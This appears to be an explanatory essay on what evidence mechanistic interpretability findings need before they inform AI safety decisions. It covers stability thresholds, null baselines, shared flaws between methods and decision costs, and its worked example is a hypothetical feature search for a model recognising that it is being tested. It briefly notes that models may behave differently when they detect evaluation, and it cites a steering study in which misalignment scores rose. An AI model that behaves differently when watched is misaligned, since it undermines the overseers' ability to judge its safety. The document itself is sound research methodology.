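Developers who want to use a nominated feature in a safety decision have no agreed standard to meet. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) states that interpretability still lacks a widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit experiments, despite repeated calls for one. Several researchers have proposed parts of such a standard, but they disagree about what evidence is sufficient.

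### Proposed thresholds and checklists

Méloux and colleagues give the most specific standard. They suggest rerunning the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. They call this guideline tentative and ask researchers who miss it to add a caveat. Their own bootstrap circuits averaged 0.56 across all models and tasks. Two lists of 12 features would have to share at least 11 to pass, because sharing 10 gives a Jaccard index of 10/14, or 0.71.

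*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) sets a threshold for the conclusion instead of the list. The analyst runs the search under every combination of settings that a competent person could defend, and fixed code turns each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers it mainly uses. The evidence is fit to file with a regulator at tolerance α if the most common statement accounts for at least 1 − α of the results.

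Mahale tried this on the recipient-naming task (IOI) in GPT-2 small, where 7,561 combinations of settings produced a circuit. The most common statement accounted for 41% of them, short of the 80% required under even the loosest tolerance. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential setting, reduced this only to 59%.

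Some of the disagreement probably comes from poor circuits. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples. A false statement can also meet the criterion if the circuits agree on it. In Mahale's null baseline, random circuits with at least 1,000 connections touched every component and always produced the same statement, so they would pass at any tolerance. A filing would therefore also need a null baseline.

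Heap and colleagues call for routine comparisons with randomised networks, and Korznikov and colleagues call for comparisons with their three frozen dictionaries. Neither group sets a pass mark, and Korznikov and colleagues ask for several seeds only "where feasible".

Carlson proposes registering the dictionary in advance. If the dictionary is public, readers can tell whether a researcher left any of its features out of the tests. Mahale registered the tests too, along with their thresholds and two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

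Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, combine many of these ideas in a five-step protocol:

1. Specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and what counts as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions or individual neurons.
3. Apply the method with different seeds and settings.
4. Measure whether attribution scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it names cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it.
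5. Report all five measurements, together with failures and unexplained behaviour.

Researchers measure whether people can use an explanation by comparing how often people predict the model's behaviour correctly with and without it. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that the full evaluation may cost too much for large studies.

A finding can do well on all of this and still be misinterpreted. Suppressing a feature in the invented search may stop the model from recognising the test, or may only make the model less likely to mention it. The developers could not tell which from a larger or more stable effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, therefore ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least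 one of them, and explain what changes if they fail.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, none of which had a section on such assumptions. They also report finding none in a second audit of 30 papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which could not include such a section.

Developers can also check whether their method supports their wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the language of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. In the invented search, recorded activity would support the claim that a feature "is active when" the model comments on a test, but claiming that the feature "contributes to" the comment would require an intervention.

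### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Under the version in force in August 2026, which Mahale quotes, the documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system" and assess the measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

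The quoted passages don't mention circuits or features, and they don't specify an error rate, a number of runs or a test of stability. That wording would allow a provider to file a circuit found in a single run.

Other fields have more detailed rules. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a 2001 standard that lists the minimum information researchers should report about experiments measuring the activity of many genes at once. They want interpretability to start with similarly minimal guidelines that researchers can revise, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They leave open who would govern such guidelines, how regulators would enforce them, and how anyone could run exhaustive tests on the largest models.

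### Three views of sufficient evidence

The case for strict error control is that a search through thousands of features will produce convincing false findings, often for people who hope to find something. A procedure that limits the error rate before anyone sees the results does not depend on their judgement, and outsiders can check whether the researchers followed it. It can also take little compute; Carlson's analyses ran in minutes on a single rented GPU, using an existing dictionary.

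But the guarantee covers only the hypothesis being tested. A feature can pass the test and still have the wrong label. A stricter limit also makes the search miss more relevant features.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, recommends judging methods by their usefulness. It proposes measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for safety goals that are hard to measure directly, and designing new methods only after simple ones such as prompting have failed. On this view, researchers don't have to settle whether a feature is "real". They have to show that using it improves a task more than a simple prompt does, and a small p-value or a plausible description isn't enough to show that.

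*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this position with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of that post, broadly agrees but objects that the post does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal.

According to the review, steering in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment raised the misalignment score from a suspicious 0% to a more believable 8%. But the steering may also have weakened the model's ethics, so the higher score is not necessarily the better estimate. Lan and colleagues argue that someone has to define "steering well" and check whether success on a benchmark carries over to deployment. A team that tries many features and keeps the most useful one will also tend to overestimate how useful it is (the winner's curse),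 so it needs to test that feature on held-out tasks.

Other researchers look for agreement between independent methods because they worry about biases that neither a corrected p-value nor a proxy task will reveal. A second method that fails for different reasons may expose a bias that repeating the first method would reproduce. Anthropic's written summaries of activations served as such a second method when they changed the interpretation of several active features in Claude Mythos Preview.

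### Methods that share a flaw

If two methods make independent errors, their evidence multiplies:

odds after both results = odds before × (w₁/f₁) × (w₂/f₂)

Suppose two methods each have an 80% chance of supporting a true claim and a 10% chance of supporting a false one, and the claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. A favourable result from one method raises that to 47%, and a favourable result from the other raises it to 88%.

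If half of each method's false results come from a shared flaw, such as a misleading cue in the prompts, the second favourable result raises the probability only to about 57%. Adding more methods with this flaw could not raise the probability above 69%, even if the methods never missed a true claim.

Different tests of the same component can share a flaw. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined claims about the roles of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. A head can be necessary for a behaviour, contain information that a probe can read, and repair the damage when researchers restore it, yet still fail a direct test of its supposed role. We would expect the same three results from a head that carries some more general information.

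*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studied how three language models explain themselves. Several methods gave encouraging results, but each failed a control for whether the effect was specific to the variable under study. In one test, copying a component's activation from another prompt changed the measured output by 0.19, while the control gave −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Each method therefore needs its own control before its agreement with another method is strong evidence.

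Before they count a second result as independent, the developers in the invented search should list what it shares with the first.

| Second source of evidence | What it shares with the search | Error that could affect both |
|---|---|---|
| The same features on new prompts | Model, dictionary and scoring rule | A misleading description of the feature |
| A dictionary with a new seed | Model, training text and usually the prompts | A correlation in the training text that merges two concepts |
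| A contrastive vector | Model and perhaps the prompts | Test prompts that also differ from ordinary ones in tone |
| Written summaries of activations | Model and activations | Information that is present but that the model does not use |
| Telling the model that it is in a test | Model and scenarios | Scenarios unlike real use |

The last comparison has the least in common with the feature search because it does not use activations. It is often easy to run, but it measures the effect of believing that a test is taking place and cannot identify which feature causes that effect.

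### When to act on a finding

The three views answer different questions, and how much each matters depends on the decision. Let q be the probability that a finding is true, given all the evidence. Acting on a false finding costs C(false alarm), and failing to act on a true one costs C(miss). Both costs are relative to making the right choice. The expected costs are

acting: (1 − q) × C(false alarm)

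not acting: q × C(miss)

Acting has the lower expected cost when

q > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The table applies this rule to two decisions, using invented values for how bad each error is. When the developers clear a model for release, the finding is that the model is safe, so a false alarm means clearing an unsafe model and a miss means holding back a safe one.

| | Starting a cheap investigation | Clearing a model for release |
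|---|---|---|
| Finding | This feature helps cause the remark | The model lacks the dangerous behaviour |
| Cost of acting if it is false | 2 (wasted staff time) | 990 (release of a harmful model) |
| Cost of not acting if it is true | 98 (an overlooked problem) | 10 (delay) |
| Probability required | 2% | 99% |

If only three of the twelve nominated features are real, then before any retest each has a 25% chance of being real. That is far above 2%, so the developers can start investigating straight away. A strict correction at this stage could discard good leads to save a little work.

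Clearing the model requires evidence about what the search missed. If the developers initially put the probability that the model has the dangerous behaviour at 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 1% only if its recall is at least 91%, as calculated earlier. If other evidence had already lowered the probability to 2%, a recall of about 50% would be enough. Limiting false discoveries does not help, because a search can keep its false discovery rate at zero by reporting nothing.

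*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar distinction for research on how models refuse harmful requests. Researchers can use findings about internal features to suggest tests of whether a safeguard holds up against other attacks or in later versions, but not to certify the model's overall safety.

The losses are rough guesses, so the developers should check whether other plausible values change the decision. If the loss from releasing a harmful model is 99 instead of 990, the required probability that the model is harmless falls to 91%. If the loss is 9,900, the required probability rises to 99.9%. A search with 40% recall that finds nothing leaves a 6.25% probability that the model is harmful, so the model would pass at the 91% threshold but fail at 99% and 99.9%. In that case the people responsible for the release have to agree on the losses before they can use the evidence to decide.

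The developers cannot calculate q from a p-value alone. Suppose a test wrongly passes 0.42% of irrelevant features and detects 80% of relevant ones. If a quarter of the nominated features are relevant, a feature that passes has about a 98% chance of being relevant. If only 1% are relevant, the chance is 66%.

### A completed report

The developers could report the invented search on one page as follows. A, B and C are the three features that passed the retest.

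| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim | Suppressing A, B or C makes the model less likely to remark that it is in a test |
| Dictionary | 32,768 features from one layer, registered before the search |
| Candidates tried | 2,000 features drawn at random (6.1% of the dictionary), 12 nominated |
| Search budget | 100 prompts per candidate, 200,000 runs of the model |
| Seeds | One for the draw of candidates; one original dictionary and ten retrained ones |
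| Stability of the list | Mean Jaccard index of 0.35 over 100 bootstrap samples of prompts, with the same candidates |
| Reappearance rate (separate 95% intervals) | A: 10 of 10 (0.69–1.00); B: 9 of 10 (0.55–1.00); C: 2 of 10 (0.03–0.56) |
| Null baseline | The remark disappeared on 20% of prompts with a sham intervention, and on 21% on average with 239 random features of similar frequency and size (highest: 28%) |
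| Held-out effect (joint 95% intervals) | On 400 new prompts, A: 38% (29–47%); B: 34% (25–43%); C: 31% (22–40%) |
| Scores in the search | A: 42%; B: 38%; C: 36% |
| Error control | Bonferroni correction for 12 features at 0.05; A, B and C each had p = 0.0042, and the other nine failed |
| Estimated recall | About 4% of the relevant features in the dictionary; unknown for features that the dictionary lacks |
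| Choices tried but dropped | Two other layers and a weaker suppression, each on 20 prompts, before registration of the retest |
| Not tested | Whether the features affect misbehaviour, and whether their descriptions are correct |

The list of twelve features is unstable. Two resampled searches shared about six of their twelve features, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.35, well below the threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest. The three features that passed the retest have stronger support, because their effects persisted on new prompts and exceeded those of all 239 random features. Their scores fell by 4 or 5 points between the search and the retest, as expected from the winner's curse.

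Feature C had an effect but rarely reappeared in other dictionaries. The developers can keep it if they limit the claim to the dictionary where they found it. Another team would probably not find C by training its own SAE.

The search tried 6.1% of the features and had an estimated 70% chance of detecting each relevant one it tried, so its estimated recall is about 4.3%. At that recall, three discoveries suggest about 70 relevant features in the dictionary, although with so few discoveries the total could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 200. The search therefore probably missed most of them.

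To apply the decision rule, suppose the developers put the probability that A has a real effect at 98%, and reviewers think there is an even chance that it represents recognition of tests rather than fiction in general. The probability that A represents recognition of tests is then about 49%. This is ample reason to investigate, but it gives no support for clearing the model, because the developers have not measured how the model behaves when it fails to recognise a test.

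### Costs, and what to report from a single run

The retest in this example takes (12 + 239) × 400 = 100,400 runs, half as many as the search. Retraining dictionaries may take more compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE for about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, ten repeats would take 120 GPU-hours, and one set of three frozen baselines would take another 36.

A check is worth running only if a possible result would change the decision. Ten more dictionaries would not change the decision to start an investigation that takes little effort. Developers deciding whether to clear a model would usually learn more by measuring the search's recall on planted behaviours.

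If they can afford only one search and one dictionary, several checks remain cheap:

- Resampling the saved scores shows how much the list depends on the prompts, and needs no new runs of the model.
- A retest of the top three features against 59 random ones takes 6,200 runs on 100 new prompts, about 3% of the cost of the search. With 59 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/60, just low enough for a Bonferroni correction over three features.
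- Listing the candidates tried and the choices dropped takes almost no computation, provided that the developers kept a record from the start.

Researchers who trained only one dictionary should write "not measured" beside the reappearance rate, because finding a feature once shows only that the rate is above zero. If they estimate the rate from the feature's crowding, as Lim and colleagues did, they should label the figure as a prediction.

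If even the small retest is impractical, researchers should call the features "nominated" and report the search scores together with the score expected from the best irrelevant candidate, 34% in this example. If the single search finds nothing, the most important numbers to report are the share of the dictionary it tried and its chance of detecting a relevant feature. Without them, a reader cannot tell a search with 4% recall from one with 90%.
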